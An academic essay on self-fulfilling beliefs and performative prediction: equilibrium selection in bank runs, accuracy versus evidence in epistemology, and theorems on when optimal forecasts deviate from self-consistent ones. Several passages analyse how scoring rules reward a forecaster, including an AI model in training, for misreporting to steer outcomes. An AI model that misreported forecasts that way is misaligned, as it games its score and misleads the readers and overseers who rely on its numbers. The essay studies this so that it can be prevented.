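Requiring the forecaster to serve her readers' interests helps in the case of the greedy owner, but readers' interests can conflict. In the case of the illegal street party, the self-consistent forecasts are 0% and 50%, and which is better depends on whether we ask the people who want to dance or the neighbours who want to sleep. Accuracy and stability may be poor reasons for choosing between these forecasts, but the forecaster can apply them without taking sides.

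### When several people must agree

The two editors who share a bank could use the outcome principle as their convention. If both want the bank to survive and each knows the other does, both can print 10%. But people who agree about which outcome is best may still fail to reach it, because each has to rely on the others.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten studied this problem in their 1988 book on choosing among equilibria in games. Suppose two people have each deposited £10,000 in a small bank. If both leave their money in, each ends up with £12,000. If either withdraws, the bank must sell its assets quickly and raises only £14,000. If only one withdraws, she gets her £10,000 back and the other gets £4,000. If both withdraw, they get £7,000 each. The table shows what you receive if you are one of the depositors.

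| | The other stays | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | £12,000 | £4,000 |
| You withdraw | £10,000 | £7,000 |

If you expect the other depositor to stay, you should stay, and if you expect her to withdraw, you should withdraw. So there are two equilibria in which each person's expectation is correct. Staying is payoff dominant, which means both people do better when they both stay than when they both withdraw.

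Withdrawing is risk dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer choice for someone who has no idea what the other person will do. If you think the other depositor is equally likely to stay or withdraw, staying is worth £8,000 on average and withdrawing is worth £8,500. Harsanyi and Selten's test for games like this one uses what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. Here a player would lose £2,000 by leaving the good equilibrium and £3,000 by leaving the bad one. They multiply the two players' losses, and the equilibrium with the larger product, here the bad one, is risk dominant. Staying is the better choice only if you are more than 60% confident that the other depositor will stay.

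When the two standards conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players would trust each other to aim for the outcome that is better for both. Harsanyi later changed his mind and relied on risk dominance. Talking beforehand may help less than one would expect, because whatever you plan to do, you gain if the other depositor stays. You would therefore promise to stay even if you were going to withdraw, and she knows this.

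Risk dominance is closely related to stability. If both depositors start with the same credence below 60% that the other will stay, and repeatedly revise it to fit the best response, they end up withdrawing, so the bad equilibrium has the wider basin. For the newspaper's bank, the forecast with the best outcome also had the wider basin, so we couldn't tell from that case which of the two standards matters more.

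Arntzenius notices a related problem for his own rule. The equilibrium that is best for one player may not be best for another, and if each aims for her own favourite, they may not reach any equilibrium. He avoids this by assuming that all the players start with the same credences and know how the others will revise theirs. But then the shared starting credences determine which equilibrium they reach, which is what his condition about utility was meant to prevent for a single person.

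The outcome principle is more plausible for a public forecast than for one member of a crowd. If the newspaper announces that the two depositors will stay, each has a reason to expect the other to stay, because each knows that the other has read it. A private belief has no such effect. Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors, and the chance of a run depends on their average credence through the same outcome map as the newspaper's forecast. If everyone has a credence of 0.9 in a run and one optimist lowers hers to 0.1, the chance of a run falls by about 0.005 percentage points. The crowd has three self-consistent credences, but while the others stay at 0.9, her only self-consistent credence is almost exactly 0.9. The run is nearly as independent of her wishes as James's stars are, and if she leaves her savings in the bank because it would be best if everyone did, she will probably lose them.

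## Whether a belief earns credit for making itself true

When a person's credence affects the outcome, the credence that would turn out most accurate may differ from the one her evidence supported beforehand. Some philosophers judge a credence by how accurate it would be if she adopted it, and others by how well it fits the evidence she already had. The two standards agree on ordinary questions, where adopting a credence doesn't affect the outcome. A lone depositor, for example, can't make the bank safe by believing that it is.

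### Sony's mathematics course

In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen sets the two standards against each other with the case of Sony, a student who has to take a course on mathematical proofs. The course will go smoothly if he does some very unpleasant preparation and will be a nightmare if he doesn't. He will prepare unless he becomes too pessimistic, because he can't make himself prepare for something when he is highly confident it will go badly. Based on the many times he has been in this position, he has a 50% chance of avoiding that pessimism.

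A credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems right for Sony. Its Brier loss is 0.25 whether or not he does badly, and accuracy is minus the Brier loss, so its expected accuracy is −0.25. If he were certain of doing badly, he almost certainly would, so the expected accuracy of certainty is close to 0. By the first standard, he should be certain that he will do badly. Marxen thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong and rejects the standard.

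If Sony's credence today settled the outcome, a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly would be too gloomy, because it isn't pessimistic enough to stop him from doing the work and probably passing. It is self-consistent only if he could still lapse later. Suppose he has a 50% chance of doing badly after any credence up to 0.8, and a 98% chance after any higher credence. The fixed points are then 0.5 and 0.98, with expected losses of 0.25 and about 0.02. The accuracy principle selects 0.98 because its expected loss is lower, even though his record supports 0.5.

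Marxen uses a harmless example to answer the suggestion that certainty of failure seems irrational only because failing would be bad for Sony. Suppose a loud noise is unlikely, but if you became certain that one was coming, you would shout across the room to warn your partner, and the shout would be a loud noise. Being certain would do you almost no harm, and you would probably be right, but you still have no good reason to expect a noise.

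### What a record of past behaviour can settle

Marxen contrasts Sony with Bob at the edge of the chasm. Bob has no record and knows only that his chance will match his credence, so his evidence doesn't favour any credence over the others. People have no firm intuition about what he should believe, which makes the Leap a poor test of either standard.

However, Bob could acquire a record. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes a yoga student whose reliable teacher tells her that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do it. The case has the same structure as the Leap. Carr argues that the student's evidence can support a middling credence. She might know from experience that she tends to stay uncertain in such situations, or neuroscientists might tell her so after scanning her brain. It would be surprising if rationality required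 her to ignore such evidence. Carr also finds it odd to suppose that one body of evidence could support both complete confidence and complete disbelief, but nothing in between.

Evidence about a person's habits can select a fixed point. In the handstand case it can select any of them, since every credence is self-consistent. It also works when the habit is strong. Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* describes Friedrich, who has a 5% chance of a terrible day at work. If he accepts that the day will be terrible, the thought depresses him and the chance is 99%. If he rejects it, the chance is 4%. These figures are consistent if he has about a 1% chance of forming the gloomy belief. If we treat 0.04 and 0.99 as the two fixed points, his record supports a credence of 0.05, very close to the lower one, and noticing that he isn't gloomy brings it to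 0.04. The accuracy principle instead selects 0.99, because its expected loss is 0.01, compared with 0.038 for 0.04.

A mixed record is less helpful. Suppose a forecaster has covered many banks like the newspaper's, and printed 10% for four in every ten and 90% for the other six. An outsider who doesn't know what she will print next should expect a run with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. But she can't adopt the outsider's number. If she prints 58%, the chance of a run is 57.5%, and if she keeps revising to match, she ends up at 10%, even though she has printed 90% more often. Her record is good evidence about what she will print as long as she doesn't use it to decide what to print.

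### Emily and the imps

Greaves devised a case called Imps to show that rating credences by how accurate they would be if adopted can reward an obviously false belief. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out. So each has a chance of 1/2 if she is certain that there is a child on the grass, and all ten will come out if she is certain that there isn't.

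If Emily believes there is a child in front of her, she is right, but the best she can do for the other ten children is a credence of 0.5 in each. Her total Brier loss is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain there is no child in front of her, her loss is 1 for that child and 0 for the others, because she can be certain that they will come out. Konek and Levinstein show that if she has credence x that there is a child in front of her, and matching credences about the others, her expected total loss is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. So by the first standard, she should deny that there is a child in front of her, even though she can see one.

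Nearly everyone finds this unacceptable or at least embarrassing. Each reply to it also has consequences for choosing among fixed points.

### Rating the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein distinguish the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record, and she couldn't correct it by swapping the items in his basket. Konek and Levinstein think a credence, like the detective's record, is good because it fits the world, and doesn't become better by making the world fit it.

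They therefore compare credences without supposing that the person adopts them. If Emily has accepted the imps' bribe, she can see that there is a child in front of her and knows that the other ten will come out. Being certain of both facts fits the world better than her own credences do, so she is irrational to hold them. If she cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe may still be her best act, but they regard that as a practical matter, like deciding whether to build a particle accelerator because it would teach us a lot.

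This reply doesn't determine which of several fixed points to adopt, because under a strictly proper scoring rule, anyone with coherent credences expects their own to be the most accurate. If Bob's credence is 0.37, he prefers 0.37 to every alternative, and the same holds for 0.9. Konek and Levinstein accept that he is rational either way.

Self-approval alone would be too lenient, since a newspaper with a credence of 0.5 in a run would also expect 0.5 to do best. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a requirement in the spirit of Lewis's principle: someone who knows the chance of an event should use that chance when estimating accuracy. This leaves the newspaper with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, just as the permissive view does. No credence qualifies in the case of a liar, so Konek and Levinstein conclude that some situations leave a person no rational option, which they attribute to the world rather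 than to a flaw in their theory.

The reply helps Sony only partly, because it no longer requires him to expect failure but still permits him to. If his credence in failure is 0.5, he has no reason to become more pessimistic, since by that credence, certainty of failure has an expected loss of 0.5, twice that of staying where he is. But if his credence in failure is already 0.98, he should approve of that credence too.

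Carr doubts that this way of comparing credences measures anyone's accuracy. Suppose the yoga student has a credence of 0.5 that she will do the handstand. She knows that if she were certain of success, she would succeed, so she should expect certainty to have a loss of 0. Yet the calculation gives certainty an expected loss of 0.5, because it includes the possibility that she is certain and falls over, which she knows can't happen. Carr concludes that the calculation measures the distance between a mathematical function and the truth, whether or not anyone's beliefs match the function.

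Carr still prefers this calculation, because the alternative has worse results. Suppose the student's credence in success, conditional on what the teacher tells her, was 0.5 all along. When she hears the teacher, conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5, while accuracy if adopted requires 0 or 1. In another of Carr's cases, the student will succeed if and only if her credence in success is at most 0.5. Her most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 in success, which makes her succeed, and a credence of 0 in failure. These violate the laws of probability because they add up to only 0.5. Carr would rather keep those laws and give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy, but she thinks that anyone who does so needs a new explanation of why we should follow the laws.

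Konek and Levinstein reply that their rules do promote accuracy, but only in the right way. If you want to give your partner a present she wants, you could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. This would work more reliably than trying to find out what she likes, but it isn't a good way to choose presents.

Marxen isn't satisfied, and compares the believer to a car trader. A new car and a used car have the same market value today, but the new one will lose value as soon as the trader buys it. A car is worth its market price however it got that price, but the trader would be foolish to ignore how buying it changes the price. Likewise, even if a credence is good only because it is accurate, someone trying to acquire accurate credences should consider how adopting a credence affects its accuracy.

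I think the comparison with presents explains what is wrong with Emily's bribe better than it explains what Bob should do. Your partner had tastes before you reached for the pill, and there was a child on the grass before Emily formed a belief about it. But in Bob's case, no probability is settled before he forms his credence, so his credence has nothing earlier to match. Whatever credence he ends up with will be accurate because he has it, so a rule against that kind of accuracy can't favour one credence over another.

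### Treating the intuition as a mistake

Pettigrew accepts that Emily should take the bribe and explains why this seems wrong. According to Marxen's account of his view, people use a rule of thumb, judging a credence by whether it fits the evidence. This is much easier than calculating expected accuracy, and it gives the same answer whenever the credence doesn't affect what it is about. The rule fails only in bizarre cases, where we shouldn't trust it.

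This reply keeps the accuracy principle and all its implications, including that Sony should expect to do badly and Friedrich should expect a terrible day. It doesn't break the bank's tie between 0.1 and 0.9. On this reply, we should discount our sense that a choice is wrong when the choice goes against the evidence.

Marxen objects that the cases aren't bizarre. You are unsure whether you will use your new toothbrush again, but if you were sure you wouldn't, you would throw it away. A basketball player has about a 30% chance of making a shot, but if she becomes certain she will miss, she changes her technique and misses. A man rarely wants burgers on a Friday, but if he were sure he was going to the burger restaurant, he would order ahead because of the long wait, and then go. In each case, certainty would be more accurate than the credence that seems reasonable.

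The problem also affects related beliefs. If Sony is certain that he will do badly, he should be nearly certain that his grades will suffer and that his parents will be frustrated with him. A rule of thumb that goes wrong this often and about so many things is hard to defend as a reliable guide to accuracy.

Our intuitions persist even after we do the calculations, but this is only weak evidence against Pettigrew, since an optical illusion also persists after we measure the lines. The number of cases is the bigger problem, because his explanation depends on such cases being rare.

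Daniel Singer gave a similar defence in his 2023 book *Right Belief and True Belief*. According to the BJPS Review of Books' *Daniel J Singer, Right Belief and True Belief*, our beliefs hardly ever affect the truth of what we are considering, so we get used to assuming that a belief is right if it is true. This defence relies on the claim Marxen disputes, that such effects are rare. Singer also borrows from ethics the idea of a sophisticated consequentialist, who judges acts by their results but doesn't recommend always calculating them. This could excuse Sony for following his evidence out of habit. But it wouldn't make 0.5 the right credence for him, and it wouldn't help the newspaper, which has done the calculation and found a tie.

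### Requiring a credence to survive its adoption

James Joyce adds the condition that only a ratifiable credence can rule out a less accurate one, as Marxen roughly puts it. A credence is ratifiable if, once you have adopted it, no other credence looks more accurate. Joyce thinks of credences as tools for making estimates and pricing bets, so a credence you would have to abandon before using it can't rule out one you could keep.

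Emily's bribe fails this condition. Once she has taken it, being certain of all eleven children looks better, with a loss of 0 instead of 1. She also couldn't rely on her new certainty that there was no child in front of her when deciding whether to kick a football blindly across the grass. The bribe therefore doesn't show that it is irrational for her to believe her eyes.

For a single yes-or-no event and a strictly proper scoring rule, a credence is ratifiable exactly when it is performatively stable, so the ratifiable credences are the fixed points. The need for a usable credence might therefore justify discarding every other credence before ranking the fixed points by accuracy, a step that accuracy alone couldn't justify.

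In the bank run, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is 100%, with a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for 10% and 90%. But printing 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6%, and at that chance a forecast of 94.6% has a lower expected loss than 100%. So 100% isn't ratifiable, and under this condition it can't rule out 10% or 90%. The condition doesn't make 100% irrational unless we also require a rational credence to be ratifiable itself. Among the ratifiable forecasts, 60% still has a higher expected loss than 10% and 90%, which remain tied.

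The condition doesn't help Sony. In the version with fixed points at 0.5 and 0.98, both credences are ratifiable, and the pessimistic one, 0.98, rules out the other because it is more accurate. Joyce accepts that self-fulfilling credences are rational in the Leap. Marxen points out that this is easy to defend there, because Bob's evidence doesn't favour any other credence, but much harder when a person's record clearly supports a different one.

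Carr criticises Joyce's earlier suggestion that we can approve of adopting a credence while disapproving of the state it leads to. The suggestion makes some sense for the student whose best option is an incoherent pair of credences. It doesn't help with the ordinary handstand case, where certainty of success is coherent and perfectly accurate. One could only object to how the student became certain, but the accuracy standard recommends that very act.

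Marxen also asks why a credence's usefulness should count only at the moment of adoption. In Marxen's example, Tamara is a physicist with one chance to win a grant that would let her answer most of her research questions. The police give her strong evidence that her son has committed a terrible crime. If she believes it, she will despair, miss the deadline and never learn the answers. If credences are instruments for facing the future, the many accurate and useful ones she would gain later seem to outweigh one false belief now. Joyce's condition rules out disbelieving the police, because doing so isn't ratifiable. But Marxen thinks Joyce's reason for the condition, taken seriously, would also require Joyce to count how useful Tamara's later credences would be.

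### Following the evidence one already had

Marxen concludes that rationality guides us to true propositions, not to beliefs that would be true if we had them. In support, Marxen argues that if it is rational to believe something, it should be rational to act as though it is probably true. Suppose Friedrich always has to see his therapist during his next lunch break after a terrible day. If today will probably be terrible, he should cancel tomorrow's lunch with his in-laws and buy them an expensive gift certificate to calm them down. But doing this would be absurd when the chance of a terrible day is 5%, so it isn't rational for him to believe that the day will be terrible.

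The argument works well for Friedrich because he has a record to act on. It works less well against someone who thinks the newspaper's forecaster may choose either 10% or 90%. Before she prints anything, she may plan to print 10% and leave her savings in the bank, or to print 90% and take them out. Either plan is coherent. Marxen's principle would count against her only if her evidence already gave a particular probability for a run.

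Marxen (2021), in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, adds a logical objection. Many philosophers accept that if it is rational to believe a claim, it is also rational to believe any weaker claim formed by adding "or" and an alternative. Marxen argues that this conflicts with the principle that it is rational to believe whatever is likely to be true if you believe it, and that we should give up the latter. The toothbrush illustrates the conflict. If you believed that you would never use it again, you would throw it away. If you believed only that you would never use it again or that a meteorite would hit your house, you would keep it, and your belief would probably be false. A defender of self-fulfilling beliefs could answer that we should assess a person's credences together. Someone who is sure that she won't use the toothbrush again is also sure of the weaker claim, and is right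 about both.

Tal and Silva's *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact* applies evidentialism, the view that rational belief depends only on one's evidence, to propositions that are true if and only if you believe them. You should believe the proposition or its negation, whichever your earlier evidence favours. If it favours neither, you should suspend judgement. But then you can see that you don't believe the proposition and that it is therefore false, so you should move to disbelieving it.

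This two-step rule selects an answer, and it selects the same one whether we ask about the proposition or its negation. When the rule is applied to credences, someone who starts at 0.5 in the threshold truth-teller moves down to 0, and a newspaper that starts at 50% moves down to 10%. Both results depend on what happens while they are undecided. In the Leap, where indecision gives Bob an even chance, he stays at 0.5.

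Tal and Silva think the rule has a serious drawback, because it requires people to adopt an attitude that they know they will have to abandon at once. They describe a case in which a high credence makes a proposition true, a low one makes it false, and any credence in between makes the proposition's chance 0.0000001 higher than the credence. If "high" means at least 0.9, someone who starts at 0.5 and keeps revising her credence to match the chance needs about four million revisions to reach 0.9.

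They therefore consider a simpler version, on which you may believe whatever your evidence puts you in a position to know. Knowing that a belief would be true once you had it is enough, even if your evidence didn't make it likely beforehand. This avoids the detour through suspended judgement, but it permits belief and disbelief equally, so it no longer selects an answer. It also implies that no false belief is ever rational. Tal and Silva discuss a weaker version that allows a belief unless it is rational to think that you aren't in a position to know it. But a one-year-old has no concept of being in a position to know, so this version seems to let her believe whatever she likes.

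## Whether the best forecast has to be self-consistent

Most of the views so far consider only the fixed points and disagree about how to choose among them. The accuracy principle includes this restriction only by stipulation, since a forecaster who cares only about expected loss has no reason to rule out other numbers. She can compare all the numbers she might publish, allowing for how each would change the outcome, and choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Machine-learning researchers call that number the performatively optimal report, and it usually isn't a fixed point.

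### Announcing a certain run

As we saw, the newspaper's best report under the Brier rule is 100%. The chance of a run is then

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

The loss is 1 if there is no run and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at the two best fixed points.

To see where the saving comes from, we can put f(x) in place of the fixed chance in the earlier formula for expected loss:

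(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)).

We can call the first term the squared error and the second the uncertainty.

| Report | Chance of a run | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

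The newspaper accepts a small error by printing 100% to make the bank more predictable. Even if it wanted to keep the forecast low, it would do better to print about 3% than 10%, although 3% understates the risk by more than half.

The best report also differs from the resulting chance under the logarithmic rule, not just the Brier rule. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong. Under it, the best report is about 97%, and the chance of a run is then about 94%. Chan, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

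### Why fixed points are rarely optimal

Suppose the newspaper is at the fixed point of 90% and considers printing 91%. The chance of a run would rise to 90.6%, so the squared error would be about 0.00001. The uncertainty would fall by 0.005, which is about 350 times the squared error. For small changes, the squared error grows with the square of the change, while the uncertainty falls in proportion to it. A small enough misreport in the right direction therefore reduces their sum.

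Under the Brier rule, this argument fails at a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 only in two coincidental cases. Either the outcome map is flat there, so a small change in the report doesn't move the chance, or the fixed point is exactly 1/2, where a small change in the chance barely affects the uncertainty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any twice-differentiable, strictly proper scoring rule (Theorem 2). If we draw an outcome map at random from a broad enough family of smooth maps, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and optimal.

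The theorem doesn't cover the endpoints. In the Leap and the threshold truth-teller, credences of 0 and 1 are fixed points with no expected loss, so no other credence can do better. But after a small change to the Leap, the best report is no longer a fixed point. Suppose Bob's chance of clearing the chasm is 0.05 + 0.9x when his credence is x. The only self-consistent credence is then 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. If he were certain of success, his chance would be 0.95 and his expected loss only 0.05.

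Proposition 1 of the same paper shows that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. The proof begins with the Leap, where every credence is a fixed point and some have better expected scores than the chosen one. It then tilts the outcome map slightly, so that only the chosen point remains fixed. If the tilt is small enough, one of the other credences still has a better expected score than the fixed point, though it now differs slightly from the chance it produces. So a good score and self-consistency can conflict even when there is only one fixed point and therefore no selection problem.

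### How far the best report can be from the truth

Theorem 3 shows that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier rule, the gap between the best report and the chance it produces is at most the absolute slope of the outcome map at that report times the report's distance from 1/2. A forecaster with little influence on the outcome therefore has little to gain from misreporting.

The error can reach this limit. Suppose a bank's chance of a run is 0.7 + 0.2x after a report of x. The only fixed point is 87.5%, with an expected loss of 0.109. The best report is 100%, which makes the chance 90% and the expected loss 0.1. The error is 10 points, equal to the slope (0.2) times the distance from 100% to 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues found in calculations that straight-line maps can reach the limit for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper maps, the largest error shrinks because the chance follows the report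 more closely and no report can go beyond 0 or 1.

The best report can be nearly accurate and still far from the fixed point. By Theorem 4, if the slope of the chance as a function of the report never exceeds L, with L below 1, the best report's distance from the only fixed point is at most the upper bound on its error divided by 1 − L, which is a weak guarantee when L is close to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the chance is 0.024 + 0.97x for reports x up to 0.8, and stays at 0.8 for higher ones. The fixed point is 80%, but the best report under the Brier rule is 0%, which is off by only 2.4 points because it makes the chance 2.4%.

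To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They defined each outcome map by five lists of probabilities. Each list gave the actual probabilities of the outcomes if the forecaster announced a particular outcome as certain. A less certain forecast produced an average of the lists, weighted by the probabilities in the forecast. They drew each list uniformly at random and searched for the forecast with the best expected quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. They abandoned 52 of the 1,000 maps because the search took more than two minutes, which left 948.

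The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.1 is about what results from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The best report was on average 0.152 from the fixed point, with a median of 0.092. Both distances tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence, and larger still when the fixed point was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

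A reader would notice these errors, but random maps don't model any particular bank or election. In the simulation, announcing an outcome was no more likely to promote that outcome than any other, whereas real forecasts often push outcomes in a predictable direction. The figures show that large errors can arise without a specially constructed example, but not how often they occur in practice.

### Forcing near-honesty with the scoring rule

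For yes-or-no questions, the exponential rules from earlier can make the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. The forecaster gains from steering in proportion to how steeply an honest forecaster's expected score rises or falls with the chance p of a yes. She loses from misreporting in proportion to how quickly that steepness changes. If the honest score grows like e^(Kp), the second quantity is K times the first at every p. The best report is then off by at most the slope of the outcome map divided by K, so the designer can shrink the error by choosing a larger K.

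The drawback is that such rules penalise some errors far more heavily than others, and Theorem 6 shows that no rule with this guarantee can avoid this. Suppose the outcome map's slope can be as large as 1. If a rule keeps the error below 0.01, then somewhere between chances of 1/4 and 3/4 it must penalise a small misreport at least seven times as heavily as the same misreport elsewhere. For an error below 0.001, the factor exceeds 10²⁰. No one could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained this way might predict much less accurately where the penalties are small.

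With three or more outcomes, this solution fails. By Theorem 7, whatever the limit on the forecaster's influence, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every outcome map within that limit. We can picture the forecasts for three outcomes as points in a triangle, with the honest forecaster's expected score as the height of a surface above it. The proof finds a nearly straight stretch of contour line, where the height is constant, and constructs an outcome map that moves the real probabilities uphill as the report moves along the contour. The error in the report barely lowers the expected score, while the uphill movement raises it. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so the report can't move sideways in this way. The unavoidable error in the proof is small, though, at little more than 1% of the slope when the slope is low.

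### Taking the outcome as given

All these problems arise because the forecaster considers how her report will affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider cases in which she treats the chance of the outcome as fixed and looks only for the report that fits it best. The retraining procedures that lead to performatively stable forecasts work this way.

They explain the difference with a two-player game. One player chooses a report to fit the chance, and the other chooses a chance to fit f of the report. If they move simultaneously, the fixed points are exactly the reports at which neither player can gain by changing only her own choice. If the first player moves first and anticipates the reply, she chooses the performatively optimal report, which for the newspaper is 100%. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*,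 draw the same contrast between Nash equilibria, in which each player responds to the other's choice, and Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits first.

An AI system's training can determine which kind of forecast it learns to make. The system tends towards a fixed point if the developer adjusts each forecast to fit the outcome that has just occurred, but towards the optimal report if it tries various forecasts and learns which earn high scores. A developer who compares several training methods by total score and keeps the best one may unintentionally reintroduce steering.

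The idea also applies to a long series of forecasts, through a quantity called regret. Suppose a rival sees each day's printed forecast and knows the outcome map, but doesn't know what will happen, and her own forecasts influence nothing. The newspaper's regret is its loss minus hers on the same events. If it prints 100% every day, she forecasts 94.6%, and the newspaper's regret grows by about 0.003 a day on average. If it prints 10% every day, she can't improve on it, so it has no regret, although its expected daily loss is 0.09, compared with 0.054 when it prints 100%.

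Theorem 10 shows that, under mild conditions including continuity, average regret goes to zero in the long run exactly when average error does. The forecasts needn't converge, and a newspaper that alternated between 10% and 90% forever would have no regret. The result depends on judging both forecasters by the events that the newspaper's forecasts produced. If we instead judged the rival by the events her own forecasts would have produced, the newspaper would have regret unless it printed 100%.

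Prediction markets can have a similar effect without requiring anyone to ignore her influence. In the paper's model, each trader submits a forecast, the market's forecast is their average weighted by capital, and the outcome responds to that average. A proper scoring rule determines each trader's pay. A trader with a small share of the capital can barely move the outcome, so she does best by predicting it accurately. For the bank whose chance of a run is 0.7 + 0.2x, a single forecaster reports 100% and is off by 10 points. In equilibrium, ten equal traders each report 88.5% when the chance is 87.7%, and with a hundred traders the error is less than a tenth of a point. If one trader is large and the rest are small, the small ones still predict accurately, but the market's forecast can be wrong.

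None of these arrangements determines which fixed point the forecast reaches. In the newspaper's bank example, a market of many small traders has equilibria near 10%, 60% and 90%. Regret-based learning, like retraining, settles at a point that depends on where it starts.

Reaching any fixed point can also be hard. For one yes-or-no question with a continuous map, repeatedly halving the interval locates a fixed point to within a millionth in 20 steps. But for forecasts with many interacting parts, Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even an approximately stable one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem they consider unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. The difficulty begins once forecasts influence outcomes slightly too strongly for Banach's theorem to guarantee a single fixed point. It would be harsh to call a forecaster irrational for missing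 a point that no feasible calculation could find, though the best-scoring report can also be hard to find.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this difficulty with the random mixtures mentioned earlier. If the forecaster's method of learning has low regret compared with the best single forecast in hindsight, picking at random among her past forecasts is approximately stable, however the outcomes respond, but this guarantee holds only on average. Suppose an event happens if and only if the forecast is at most 1/2, and each new forecast is the average of all the outcomes so far. If the first forecast is 0, the sequence is 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. In the long run no single number would have done better on the same events, yet almost every forecast was off by about half, because each event was certain to happen or certain not to.

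### Paying only for the error

Another response is to leave the uncertainty out of the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes penalising a forecaster only for the gap between her report and the chance it produces. Whoever pays her can't observe that chance, but can estimate the squared gap without bias from several outcomes with the same chance.

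Suppose the newspaper prints one forecast x for two similar but independent banks. It receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if both suffer runs, a penalty of x² if neither does, and a reward of x(1 − x) if exactly one does. If the chance of a run at each bank is q, the expected penalty, net of the reward, is (x − q)². Printing 100% now has an expected penalty of 0.003, while printing 10%, 60% or 90% has none. The rule therefore favours printing a fixed point, but it doesn't favour any fixed point over another. The method needs at least two comparable events, so it can't score a forecast about a bank that is unlike any other.

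The same paper considers forecasts that are conditional on the factor through which they influence the outcome. If officials impose social distancing whenever an epidemic forecast is alarming, a single forecast of many cases may prevent the cases it predicts. A pair of forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none, can be right whatever the officials decide, provided the forecasts affect cases only through that decision.

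This makes correct forecasts possible but doesn't guarantee that the forecaster will give them. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success under one plan and 25% under another, and a manager follows the plan with the higher forecast. If the forecasts are honest, the manager chooses the 50% plan and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for that plan, the manager chooses the 25% plan, the expected loss falls to about 0.19, and nobody tests the false forecast.

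*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses this by putting several forecasters in zero-sum competition, where one's gain is another's loss. Making the manager choose a more predictable plan no longer helps a forecaster, because it makes the task easier for everyone. The paper's result is about choosing between actions, but we can try the idea on the two editors who cover the same bank. Suppose each editor's score is the other's Brier loss minus her own. Uncertainty about whether a run will happen adds equally to both losses and cancels out, so on average the editor whose forecast is closer to the actual chance of a run scores higher.

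Depositors respond to the average of the two forecasts. If both editors print 90%, one of them can gain by switching to 20%. The average then falls to 55% and the chance of a run becomes 53.8%, which is closer to 20% than to 90%. If both print 60%, either can gain by moving up or down a point. But if both print 10%, neither can gain by switching. Even an editor who switched to 100% would raise the average only to 55%, which is below the tipping point of 60%, and the chance of a run would still be closer to 10% than to 100%.

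The competition therefore selects 10%, and would still do so if the editors forecast survival instead of a run. But this depends on where the tipping point lies. If it were at 50%, an editor could gain by abandoning any number they had both printed. The argument also assumes that each editor is trying to beat the other, so it gives a lone reasoner no reason to prefer 10%.

### What could justify the requirement

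Perdomo proved that self-consistent forecasts can match outcomes perfectly and still have the highest possible expected squared error, when each alternative is judged by the outcomes it would produce. In the altered Leap, for example, Bob's expected loss is 0.05 + 0.8x(1 − x). This is greatest at x = 0.5, so his only self-consistent credence is the worst one he could have if only expected loss matters.

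The best defence of self-consistency for published forecasts is still that readers can rely on the number. A reader who knew the newspaper's outcome map could translate "100%" back into 94.6%, but most readers don't know it. Under the Brier rule, the best report is often exactly 0 or 1, so very different banks can get the same forecast. The newspaper's bank and the one with a chance of 0.7 + 0.2x would both get 100%, although the second is almost twice as likely to survive. Self-consistent forecasts would let readers tell the two apart without knowing the outcome maps.

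Bob has no readers, but earlier arguments still count against his being certain of success when he knows his chance is 0.95. He would violate Lewis's principle, overpay for bets and hold a credence that isn't ratifiable. These are good reasons to reject certainty, but they don't depend on ranking credences by expected loss.

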